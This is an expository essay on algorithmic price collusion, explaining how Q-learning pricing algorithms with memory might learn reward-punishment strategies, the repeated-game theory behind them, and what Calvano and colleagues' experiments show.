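# Reward-punishment strategies learned by algorithms with memory, and collusion in repeated games

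## The pricing game, the learning algorithm and what it remembers

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing firms each run their own pricing software and prices settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. Such software is common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had already automated their pricing. Competition law has traditionally tried to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between merchants, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes. But software that learns its prices by trial and error can arrive at high prices without such a deal.

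Some of these algorithms remember recent prices, so they can respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own. If they do so regularly, price cuts stop being profitable. The question is whether such algorithms can learn to punish price cuts, and whether this keeps prices high in a wider range of cases. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) suspected that it does, though their own model in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* has no memory. They wrote that once algorithms can learn to reward and punish, "their collusive behavior will increase substantially".

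That is a conjecture, and other researchers dispute it. The assumption is that algorithms with memory learn to punish, and the prediction is that prices rise as a result. Calvano and colleagues' experiments support the assumption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern from those experiments and concluded that it does not deter a rival who picks the most profitable way to cut its price. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that algorithms that condition on last period's prices can lock in a high price simply because no firm ever tried undercutting. That result is awkward for both sides, because the algorithms have memory but it plays no part in keeping the price high.

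### The game

The smallest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Write $r_{DC}$ for the payoff of a player who defects while the other cooperates, and likewise for the other three cases. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the usual conditions:

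$$r_{DC} > r_{CC} > r_{DD} > r_{CD}, \qquad 2r_{CC} > r_{CD} + r_{DC}.$$

Under the first condition, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the game is played only once, both players therefore defect and do worse than if they had both cooperated. The second condition makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other.

Competition on price has the same structure with more options. Much of the research uses one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues specified in 2020 and many later authors have copied. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each period they choose their prices at the same moment, and demand follows what economists call the logit formula:

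$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the fraction of customers who buy from firm $i$, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying from neither. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the two products seem to buyers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheaper firm takes the whole market. Firm $i$ earns $(p_i - 1)q_i$ per period.

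This market has two benchmark prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price if the game is played once, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is about 1.93. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) reports a profit per firm of about 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, which is about 50% higher. The monopoly price is higher because a firm that raises its price alone loses buyers both to its rival and to the option of buying nothing, while firms that raise their prices together lose buyers only to the option of buying nothing. With equal prices, the best margin over cost is $\mu/(1-q)$ when each firm sets its price alone and $\mu/(1-2q)$ when they raise prices together. The margin roughly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.93, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

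Now restrict each firm to these two prices. The demand formula gives the following profits for the firm that chooses the row.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.93** | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. The low price earns more whichever price the rival charges, so two firms that meet once both charge 1.47. The gain from undercutting is larger when firms can choose from a finer set of prices. If the rival charges the monopoly price, the best single-period reply is to cut to about 1.66, which earns 0.41 and leaves the rival with 0.20.

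In the simulations the firms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They play the same one-period game, called the stage game, every period, which makes this a repeated game. The firms discount future profits by a factor of $\delta = 0.95$, so a profit next period counts for 95% of the same profit now. A constant profit earned forever is then worth 20 times its one-period amount, which makes permanent monopoly profits worth 6.75 and permanent competitive profits worth 4.46.

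### The learning algorithm

The algorithms start without the demand formula. Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning each situation it can distinguish, and a column for each action, which here is a price. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is its current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues initially set each entry to the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival who chooses at random.

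Each period begins with the algorithm looking up the row for the current state $s$ and picking a price $a$, usually the one with the highest entry. It collects a profit $\pi$ and lands in a new state $s'$. Then it revises the one entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right].$$

The term in brackets is a new estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the highest entry in the row for the current state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Calvano and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.15$ for most of their detailed results.

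An example with invented table entries shows the arithmetic. Suppose both firms charged 1.93 last period, and one firm's entry for charging 1.66 in that state stands at 5.00. The firm tries 1.66, its rival stays at 1.93, and the firm earns 0.41. The new state is "own price 1.66, rival's price 1.93". If the best entry in that row is 5.20, the update gives

$$0.85 \times 5.00 + 0.15 \times (0.41 + 0.95 \times 5.20) = 4.25 + 0.15 \times 5.35 \approx 5.05.$$

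The firm's estimate of the value of undercutting has now risen slightly. But suppose the best entry in the new row had been 4.60, because the rival had tended to answer such cuts with low prices of its own. The bracket would then come to 4.78 and the revised entry to 4.97, so the estimate would fall even though the firm earned the same 0.41 from its cut. Punishment can affect the table only in this way. The algorithm, which has no concept of a threat, revises its estimate of a price cut using a row of numbers that reflect what tends to follow one. The immediate profit plays a small part in the update, accounting for only 0.41 of the 5.35 in the original calculation.

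An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest entry would never find out whether it had misjudged the other prices. To explore, the algorithm therefore ignores the table with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and picks a price at random. Calvano and colleagues make this probability decline over time, with $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$. With $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the value used for their most detailed results, the algorithm still explores in two periods out of three after 100,000 periods, and in about one out of fifty after a million. Random choices alone bring it to each cell of the table roughly 20 times. Calvano and colleagues treat learning as finished once the price with the highest entry in every state has stayed the same, for both algorithms, for 100,000 consecutive periods. Each algorithm then has a fixed rule that assigns one price to each state.

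Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best rule for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment, provided it tries every action in every state often enough. This guarantee does not hold for two Q-learners in the same market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it learns. Theory gives no general assurance that their strategies will settle down, or that they will be best replies to each other if they do, so researchers have to check both after training.

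### Memory as the state

Nothing in the update formula mentions memory. Memory comes in through the definition of the state. An algorithm with memory of length $k$ takes as its state the prices that all the firms, itself included, charged in the last $k$ periods. With $n$ firms and $m$ possible prices there are $m^{nk}$ such histories, and each row has $m$ entries, so the table has $m^{nk+1}$ cells. The numbers grow quickly:

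| Firms | Prices | Memory $k$ | States | Table cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 225 | 3,375 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 50,625 | 759,375 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 3,375 | 50,625 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The last row is the prisoner's dilemma with a one-period memory, which Bertrand and colleagues analyse. It has four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) and two actions in each. The second row is the standard test market. A rule there picks one of 15 prices for each of 225 states, so there are $15^{225}$ possible rules, a number with 265 digits. An economist presumably would not recognise the great majority of them as strategies.

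A longer memory makes every strategy harder to learn, because Q-learning updates only one cell per period. Going from $k=1$ to $k=2$ multiplies the number of cells by 225, so an algorithm with the same amount of exploration would visit each cell far less often. But a longer memory also lets the algorithm represent more elaborate strategies, and it is not obvious in advance which effect matters more.

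With $k=1$, the algorithm can already follow a rule such as charging 1.93 if both firms last charged 1.93, but dropping to 1.54 if the rival charged 1.66. The state also includes its own last price, so the algorithm can respond differently to a rival's price cut than to its own.

With $k=0$ none of this is possible. The table shrinks to a single row of 15 numbers, and the algorithm charges the price with the highest number. Its state is the same whatever its rival charged, so once learning is over, it responds to a price cut and a price rise with the same price. During learning, a rival's cut has a weak indirect effect, because it lowers the algorithm's profit and therefore the entry for the price the algorithm was charging. Enough bad periods can make it switch to another price. But low profits from any other cause would have the same effect, so this cannot amount to a rule of the form "if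 you cut, I cut". This is why *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) divides the literature into two strands, according to whether the algorithms retain past actions. The lack of memory also makes $k=0$ the natural control, because a learned strategy of retaliation cannot explain high prices between memoryless algorithms.

The state can be something other than last period's prices. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let firms change their prices at random moments. They compare algorithms that have no state with algorithms that observe either the rival's current price or its average price since the algorithm's own last price change. All of these are Q-learners, but they differ in whether and how the state reflects a rival's price cut.

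### Measuring high prices, and calling them collusion

To compare outcomes, researchers put them on a scale between the two benchmarks. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain. If $\bar\pi$ stands for the average profit per firm once learning has finished, $\pi^N$ for the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ for the monopoly profit, this measure equals

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

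A $\Delta$ of 0 is full competition and a $\Delta$ of 1 is perfect collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply the same idea to prices and call the result the collusion index:

$$CI = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}.$$

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), deep-learning algorithms in the same market reach an average price of 1.646, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.38.

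The two scales are easy to confuse, partly because Conjeaud and colleagues use the name "collusion index" for a measure computed from profits, which is a profit gain in the terms used here. The scales can differ widely because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. A price halfway between the benchmarks already brings about 71% of the extra profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report an average collusion index of 0.67, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.87 if both firms charge the same steady price. That is close to the average profit gain of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report for their main experiment.

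Small profit gains also need careful interpretation because they can result from rounding alone. The competitive price falls between two of the 15 permitted prices, and Calvano and colleagues point out that two firms that both settle on the nearest permitted price above it show a profit gain of about 12%.

Neither scale shows why prices are high, and the two meanings of "collusion" differ on whether the reason matters. In the looser sense, collusion means supracompetitive prices, which are any prices above the competitive level. The stricter sense comes from the economics of cartels. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) writes that "collusion is not the same as charging supracompetitive prices". If firms persuaded the government to set a price floor, for example, they would all charge high prices, but no firm's restraint would depend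 on what its rivals might do next. For Harrington, collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, in which each firm's strategy rewards the others for charging the high price by charging it too, and punishes them for abandoning it. He compares this to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment must be severe enough to make price cuts unprofitable, and imposing it must be in the punishing firm's interest, or rivals would not believe the threat.

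Calvano and colleagues adopt this stricter sense, and use an earlier study to show why it matters. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners compete in a market where firms choose quantities. The algorithms held back output, which raised prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But short-sighted algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, cut output even more, so it is hard to attribute the effect to punishment. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) later called collusion genuine when algorithms keep prices high because retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable, and spurious when they do so because they have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable.

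Calvano and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the difference between genuine and spurious collusion matters to customers, because firms would quickly drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise but would have no reason to drop one that genuinely colludes. The argument seems weaker than it looks. Harrington's paper opens with a manager who adopts pricing software, sees profits rise, and keeps it with little or no idea of how it works. That manager would also keep spuriously colluding software, since the accounts don't show the extra profit that a price cut would have earned. The distinction matters more when a rival arrives who looks for that profit, because the rival could earn it by undercutting spuriously high prices, whereas a working punishment would take it away again.

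## What punishment can sustain in theory, and how much memory it needs

A firm that undercuts its rival earns more at once, and loses by it later if the rival retaliates. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per period while both firms charge the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi^P$ its profit in each period of punishment. If the punishment lasts $T$ periods and both firms then go back to the high price, undercutting does not pay as long as

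$$\pi^D - \pi^C \;\le\; (\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)\,(\pi^C - \pi^P).$$

The left side is today's gain, and the right side is the later loss, discounted to today. This is the no-deviation condition. For a punishment that never ends, the sum of powers equals $\delta/(1-\delta)$, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^P}.$$

The standard test market satisfies this condition easily. The best cut from the monopoly price raises a firm's profit by about 0.074 for one period, and each period at the competitive price costs the firm about 0.115. At $\delta = 0.95$, a single period of punishment costs 0.109 after discounting, which exceeds the gain. If the punishment is permanent, the monopoly price can be sustained at any discount factor above about 0.39.

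### The folk theorem

Under grim trigger, the simplest punishment strategy, each firm charges the high price until somebody deviates, then charges the competitive price forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game), showed that grim trigger sustains any outcome that gives every player more than the equilibrium of the stage game does, provided the players discount the future little enough. The threat is credible because once both firms charge the competitive price, neither gains by charging anything else. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' strategies are best replies to each other after every history, including those in which somebody has cheated.

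Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. Their benchmark is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds optimally. In the test market, a rival that charges its cost of 1 holds the other firm to about 0.069 per period, well below the 0.223 it earns at the competitive price. The folk theorem states that in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the minimax payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

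This is hard to prove because harsh punishments also hurt the punisher. One remedy is to threaten to punish anyone who fails to carry out a punishment, then to back that threat with another, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this fails. The punisher loses 2 per period while the victim gets 0, so each punishment in the series has to last longer than the one it enforces. But with discounting, the distant part of a long punishment counts for almost nothing, so eventually no punishment is long enough to enforce the one before it.

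Their own strategies avoid the escalation. After any deviation, both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original path. If either deviates during those periods, the count starts again, so refusing to take part only postpones the return to good payoffs. With three or more players, the proof also needs a way to reward individual players for having punished, and the theorem can fail without one. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, and no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are.

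Patience matters because of the sum in the no-deviation condition. With $\delta$ close to 1, a punishment of $T$ periods counts for nearly $T$ times its one-period cost, so a long enough punishment can outweigh any gain. At $\delta = 0.3$, the sum never exceeds 0.43, whatever the length. The players must also not know when the game will end. If they know which period is the last, nothing deters defection in that period, hence nothing deters it in the period before, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation unravels back to the start. (Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing an "irrational" opponent can restore it.)

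The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible in equilibrium but does not determine which one occurs. Charging the competitive price forever is an equilibrium at every discount factor, and for patient firms so is a wide range of other outcomes, including the monopoly price. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that how players actually play the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an empirical matter. The same is true of learning algorithms, arguably more so, because the theorem assumes players who already know the game and each other's strategies.

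### Penal codes and the stick and carrot

A punishment strategy could be enormously complicated, with a different response to each kind of deviation, to each deviation from those responses, and so on. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that almost all of this is redundant. Every outcome that some pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce is also the outcome of a simple one, which needs only $n+1$ paths for $n$ players: the path the players intend to follow, and one punishment path for each player. If player $j$ deviates from any path, including its own punishment, everyone moves to the start of $j$'s punishment path. It makes no difference how large the deviation was. Abreu remarks that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Such a set of paths is a simple penal code if it satisfies, at every point on every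 path,

$$\text{gain of } j \text{ from deviating now} \;\le\; \delta\,\bigl[V_j(\text{rest of the current path}) - V_j(\text{punishment path of } j)\bigr],$$

where $V_j$ is $j$'s discounted payoff from the next period onwards. This is the no-deviation condition again, now applied to the punishments as well.

Researchers now use penal codes to describe what pricing algorithms learn. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that colluding Q-learners implicitly follow a penal code. Calvano and colleagues' experiments motivate this modelling assumption, but Sivachandran and Paleja do not prove it. A drop in price after a deviation does not establish that the algorithms follow a penal code, because a penal code has to satisfy the inequality after every history.

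For firms in symmetric positions, the harshest credible punishments are simple. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, characterised them as a short spell of very low profits (the stick) followed by a return to collusion (the carrot). The stick is credible because firms accept it in order to reach the carrot. Abreu also found that the carrot is the most collusive outcome such punishments can sustain, in a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (yyasuda, 2010).

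Suppose both firms in the test market answer any deviation by charging 1 for one period, which earns them nothing, and then return to the monopoly price. Undercutting the monopoly price gains a firm 0.074 and costs it $0.337\,\delta$, so the threat deters undercutting if $\delta$ is at least 0.22. A firm could also refuse to take part in the punishment. The firm's best price while its rival charges 1 is about 1.32, which earns it 0.069. But refusing restarts the punishment and again costs the firm $0.337\,\delta$, so it is unprofitable if $\delta$ is at least 0.20. One period of punishment therefore sustains the monopoly price at discount factors down to 0.22, whereas grim trigger needs at least 0.39.

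The simulated firms cannot use a stick of this kind, because their lowest permitted price is 1.43, and if both charge it, each still earns about 0.205 per period, not much less than at the competitive price. The price grid therefore allows only mild punishments in any one period. This does not prevent collusion at $\delta = 0.95$, as the figures above show, but the experiments cannot test whether algorithms would learn harsher punishments if the grid allowed them.

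Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that threats of punishment may fail to sustain cooperation when players can renegotiate. If a punishment also hurts the punisher, both sides would gain after a deviation by agreeing to skip the punishment, and players who expect this are not deterred from deviating. Farrell and Maskin show that the possibility of renegotiation often limits how much cooperation players can sustain. The objection has less force against pricing software that has finished learning and cannot communicate, because its responses are fixed. It could apply again if the firms' managers can override the software.

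### How long a punishment must last

Kasberger and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma small enough to work out by hand. A player who defects alone gets 50, two defectors get 25 each, and a player who cooperates alone gets 12. Two cooperators each get $R$, which is 32, 40 or 48. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains $50 - R$ once, and each later round of mutual defection gives the player $R - 25$ less than mutual cooperation would.

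Grim trigger needs a memory of only one round here. Each player cooperates if both cooperated last round, and otherwise defects. Once either player defects, both defect in the next round, and therefore in every round after that. This permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if $\delta \ge (50-R)/25$.

Win-stay, lose-shift also needs one round of memory. It cooperates if and only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. After a lone defection the choices differ, so both players defect in the next round. Their choices then match, so both cooperate again. The punishment lasts one round, and it deters defection if $50 - R \le \delta(R-25)$.

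With a longer memory, the rule becomes to defect if the two players' choices differed in any of the last $k$ rounds, and otherwise to cooperate. A lone defection is then followed by $k$ rounds of mutual defection. A player who cooperates during those rounds gets 12 instead of 25 and restarts the count, so both players do better by carrying out the punishment. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each punishment deters defection.

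| Punishment | Memory needed | $R=32$ | $R=40$ | $R=48$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | never | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Two rounds | 2 | never | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Three rounds | 3 | 0.925 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Five rounds | 5 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Permanent (grim trigger) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

At $R=48$, a defector gains only 2 and loses 23 in each round of punishment, so the length of the punishment hardly matters. At $R=32$, a defector gains 18 and loses 7 in each round of punishment. Even a perfectly patient player would not be deterred by one round, or by two, which mean a loss of at most 14. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at $R=32$ and $\delta=0.95$, but this appears to be a mistake, because the defector gains 18 and loses only 6.65 after discounting. This matters for their finding that algorithms nearly always defect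 in that setting, even with extensive exploration, because win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium that the algorithms could have learned there.

The table also shows that longer memory allows punishments of intermediate length but does not make cooperation possible at lower discount factors. In this game the minimax payoff is 25, so permanent defection is the worst possible punishment, and grim trigger delivers it with one round of memory. If both players defected last round and remember nothing else, they cannot tell the first round of a punishment from the third. A fixed rule must prescribe the same action in both cases, so after mutual defection the players either return to cooperation at once or never do. With a longer memory, they can count the rounds of punishment and then return to cooperation.

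An equilibrium requires that the threat of punishment deter defection and that the victim be willing to carry it out. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous choice. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they take turns defecting from then on, and each gets 50 and 12 in alternation. With $R=32$, the first defection is unprofitable only if $\delta$ is at least 0.9. The victim faces the same comparison, because it gets 50 and 12 in alternation if it retaliates and 32 every round if it lets the defection pass. So when $\delta$ is above 0.9, the threat strictly deters defection, but the victim would do better not to carry it out.

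### Price wars that nobody started

If players never made mistakes and saw everything, the length of a punishment would hardly matter, because a threat that works is never carried out. In a real market, a firm may see only its own sales, which can fall because a rival has cheated or because demand is weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem. Their firms choose how much to produce and observe the market price, but not each other's output, so a low price may mean either cheating or poor demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then all switch to the output of the one-shot game for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

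In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and weak demand sets off every price war. The firms may all understand this, but they fight anyway because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. Since price wars are part of how the cartel works, a period of low prices is weak evidence that it has broken down.

A version of the same problem in Kasberger and colleagues' game shows how much memory can be worth. Let $R=32$ and $\delta=0.95$, and suppose the players do not see each other's choices directly. A defection always produces a bad signal, but bad luck also produces one in 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate. Three rounds of punishment are now too few, because bad luck will interrupt future cooperation and a cooperator sometimes gets punished too. The expected loss from defecting is 15.9, which is less than the gain of 18. Four rounds raise the loss to 19.9, which is enough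 to deter defection. The players then earn a discounted average of about 30.95 per round, since cooperation resumes after an accidental punishment. Under grim trigger, the first accident ends cooperation for good, and the average falls to 28.6. Grim trigger is the only workable choice here for players with a one-round memory, because one round of punishment is too short. Being able to count four rounds of punishment would raise their average by more than 2 per round.

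Learning algorithms create accidents of their own when they explore, so a rule that never forgives would have trouble sustaining cooperation during that time. This is some reason to expect them to use finite punishments, though theory alone does not settle whether they can learn any.

### When the price itself keeps count

The classic folk theorem lets players condition on everything that has ever happened, which no pricing algorithm with a finite table can do. One might expect a short memory to rule out most of the equilibria. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved that this need not be so. If the set of available actions is rich enough, sufficiently patient players can sustain the outcomes of the folk theorem while remembering only the previous period. (With two players, the result needs the further condition that both can be punished in common.)

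Players can store information about the past in their actions. If they vary their actions very slightly depending on what happened earlier, last period's actions contain a coded record of the whole history. Such small variations change payoffs only slightly, so players who strictly preferred to comply with the original equilibrium still do.

A pricing example needs nothing so fine. Suppose that two firms in the test market remember one period and follow this rule:

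- If both charged 1.93 last period, charge 1.93.
- If both charged 1.47, charge 1.51.
- If both charged 1.51, charge 1.54.
- If both charged 1.54, charge 1.93.
- In every other case, charge 1.47.

A firm that undercuts sets off three periods of low prices, at 1.47, 1.51 and 1.54, before both firms return to 1.93. All these prices are on the 15-price grid, rounded here to two decimals. At $\delta = 0.95$, the firm loses about 0.28 from the punishment, more than the 0.074 it gained by undercutting. Neither firm needs to remember when the punishment began, because the last price shows how far it has progressed. One period of memory is therefore enough, in principle, for punishments that last several periods and end gradually. The same strategy is impossible in the two-action prisoner's dilemma, because there are no spare actions to mark the stages of the punishment.

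Such a record is reliable under this rule because the two firms' prices match at every stage. If one firm deviates alone, the prices differ and the punishment restarts, so neither firm can fake a later stage by itself. If two stages required the same price from one firm but different prices from the other, the second firm could deviate to make one stage look like the other and steer play to its advantage. Barlo and colleagues give examples of outcomes that are equilibria with full memory but that players with a one-period memory cannot achieve. These examples survive small changes in the payoffs.

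Strictly, the theorem applies to games with a continuum-like supply of actions, not to a finite set such as 15 prices. For finite sets, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) proves that sufficiently patient players who remember a fixed number of periods can come as close as desired to any outcome above the (pure-strategy) minimax payoffs. The number of periods depends on how close they need to come. Some approximation is unavoidable because the play of players with finite memory and finitely many actions must eventually cycle.

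This result is harder than it looks, and an earlier version of the work, *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (2011), uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. Suppose two players take turns defecting on each other, and threaten to defect forever if either departs from the pattern. If their memory is finite, however long, the evidence of a departure eventually reaches the edge of what they can remember. One of the players can then make the move that the old pattern would have called for. In the next round, neither player remembers the departure, and the alternation resumes. The player who made that move prefers this to endless defection, so the threat is not credible.

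The solution is to insert a recognisable sequence into normal play, which Barlo and colleagues compare to a ritual. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can consist of two or more rounds of mutual cooperation at the start of each cycle, followed by at least one round of mutual defection. During a punishment both players defect, and they return to normal play only by playing this sequence, which signals that the cycle has begun again. No single player can fake the signal, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation requires both players to change their actions. Once the signal has been played, the players no longer need to remember what came before it.

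The theorems show that short memories can represent punishment strategies, but they give little reason to expect that trial and error will find them. Both firms' tables need matching entries for every stage of the punishment. If one firm returns to 1.93 a period early, the record no longer matches the expected stage in the other firm's table, and the punishment restarts.

Limited memory makes a learned strategy easier to check. Jones and Zhang (2004) proved that if a player's opponents base their actions on certain limited information about the past, the player's best rule using that same information is also the best rule overall. Lin, Tang and colleagues found that against a strategy with memory $k$ in an infinitely repeated two-player game, one of the best replies also has memory $k$, though they show that this can fail when the game has a known end. To test whether a trained algorithm's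 punishment deters a rival, a researcher can therefore freeze the algorithm's rule and compute the best reply over 225 states. A rival that remembered all past prices could do no better. The result does not extend to a rival that is still learning.

### Why yesterday's prices matter at all

In the test market, demand and costs depend only on current prices. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), call a variable payoff-relevant if it enters a firm's profit directly, and they study strategies that depend only on such variables. When firms set prices simultaneously, as in the test market, past prices are not payoff-relevant. Firms using these strategies would then treat each period as a separate one-shot game and charge the competitive price.

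Under simultaneous pricing, last period's prices are useful to a firm only if they help predict what its rival will do. A firm loses nothing by ignoring them if its rival does too, but they matter a great deal if the rival punishes price cuts. Punishment is in this sense self-supporting, and it is possible only because the designer included last period's prices in the state.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, firms take turns setting prices, and each price stays in force for two periods. A firm that is about to move therefore faces a price that its rival cannot yet change. That price is payoff-relevant because it directly affects the firm's sales. A strategy is then a response to the rival's current price, so the firm doesn't need to remember anything earlier.

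High prices can survive under these conditions. In one example, the products are identical, production is free, and the firms can charge any of seven prices from 0 to 1. The monopoly price is 1/2, and two firms sharing the market at that price each earn 4.5 per period in the example's units. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 immediately earns 8. Its rival then cuts to 1/6 and takes all the customers, and eventually one of the firms returns to 1/2. At $\delta=0.95$, staying at the monopoly price is worth 90 and starting the price war is worth about 85, so neither firm cuts its price.

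The same market has a second equilibrium, called an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices never settle. The firms undercut each other step by step until the price reaches zero. Each then waits for the other to raise its price first, and when one does, the undercutting begins again. Maskin and Tirole prove that in every equilibrium of their model, profits stay above the competitive level by some margin. In a symmetric Edgeworth cycle with patient firms, the firms' average joint profit is at least half the monopoly profit.

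How to interpret an algorithm's response to a price cut therefore depends on whether firms set prices in turn or simultaneously. If they take turns, an algorithm that responds with a deeper cut may be trying to win customers immediately, so the response is not by itself evidence of a punishment strategy. If they move simultaneously, the rival's old price no longer affects sales, so responding to it can be profitable only because of what that price implies about the rival's next moves. Calvano and colleagues chose simultaneous pricing partly because software can change prices quickly, so it is hard to justify assuming that firms commit to a price for two periods. They also suspect that this commitment makes coordination easier, which would bias experiments towards high prices. Simultaneous pricing makes the test more demanding, since two algorithms that remember past prices can also learn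 to ignore them and charge the competitive price forever.

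## The view that algorithms with memory learn to punish price cuts

When Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learners with a one-period memory in the test market, prices ended up high in almost every session. Earlier researchers had also seen Q-learners charge high prices, but this study was new in examining how the trained algorithms respond when one of them cuts its price. These responses are the main evidence that algorithms with memory learn to punish.

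### High prices, and replies close to the best

Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, in which two algorithms play each other until neither has changed its strategy for 100,000 periods in a row. Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment for 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. When exploration fades fastest, an algorithm visits each cell of its table through random choices only about four times, which they consider barely enough for decent learning. When exploration fades slowest, the number is about 450. Nearly all sessions reached stable strategies, after 400,000 to several million periods.

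The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for all these combinations, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. In the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the average profit gain was 85%, and the sessions ended in several ways:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Sessions in which both rules are best replies |
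|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
| Constant but different prices | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Prices alternate in a two-period cycle | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycles | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 84.9% | 50.5% |

The last column comes from a calculation made after training. Calvano and colleagues held one algorithm's rule fixed, which let them compute the other firm's best reply exactly, and compared that reply with what the other algorithm had learned. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's rule was a best reply to the other's, starting from the prices they had settled on.

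In the remaining sessions, at least one firm could have done better, but usually not by much. The average shortfall over all sessions was 0.2% of discounted profit, which implies roughly 0.4% in the sessions without mutual best replies. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent can do little to exploit these algorithms after training, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this. Sessions with mutual best replies also had slightly higher profits than the rest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if high prices came mainly from poor play.

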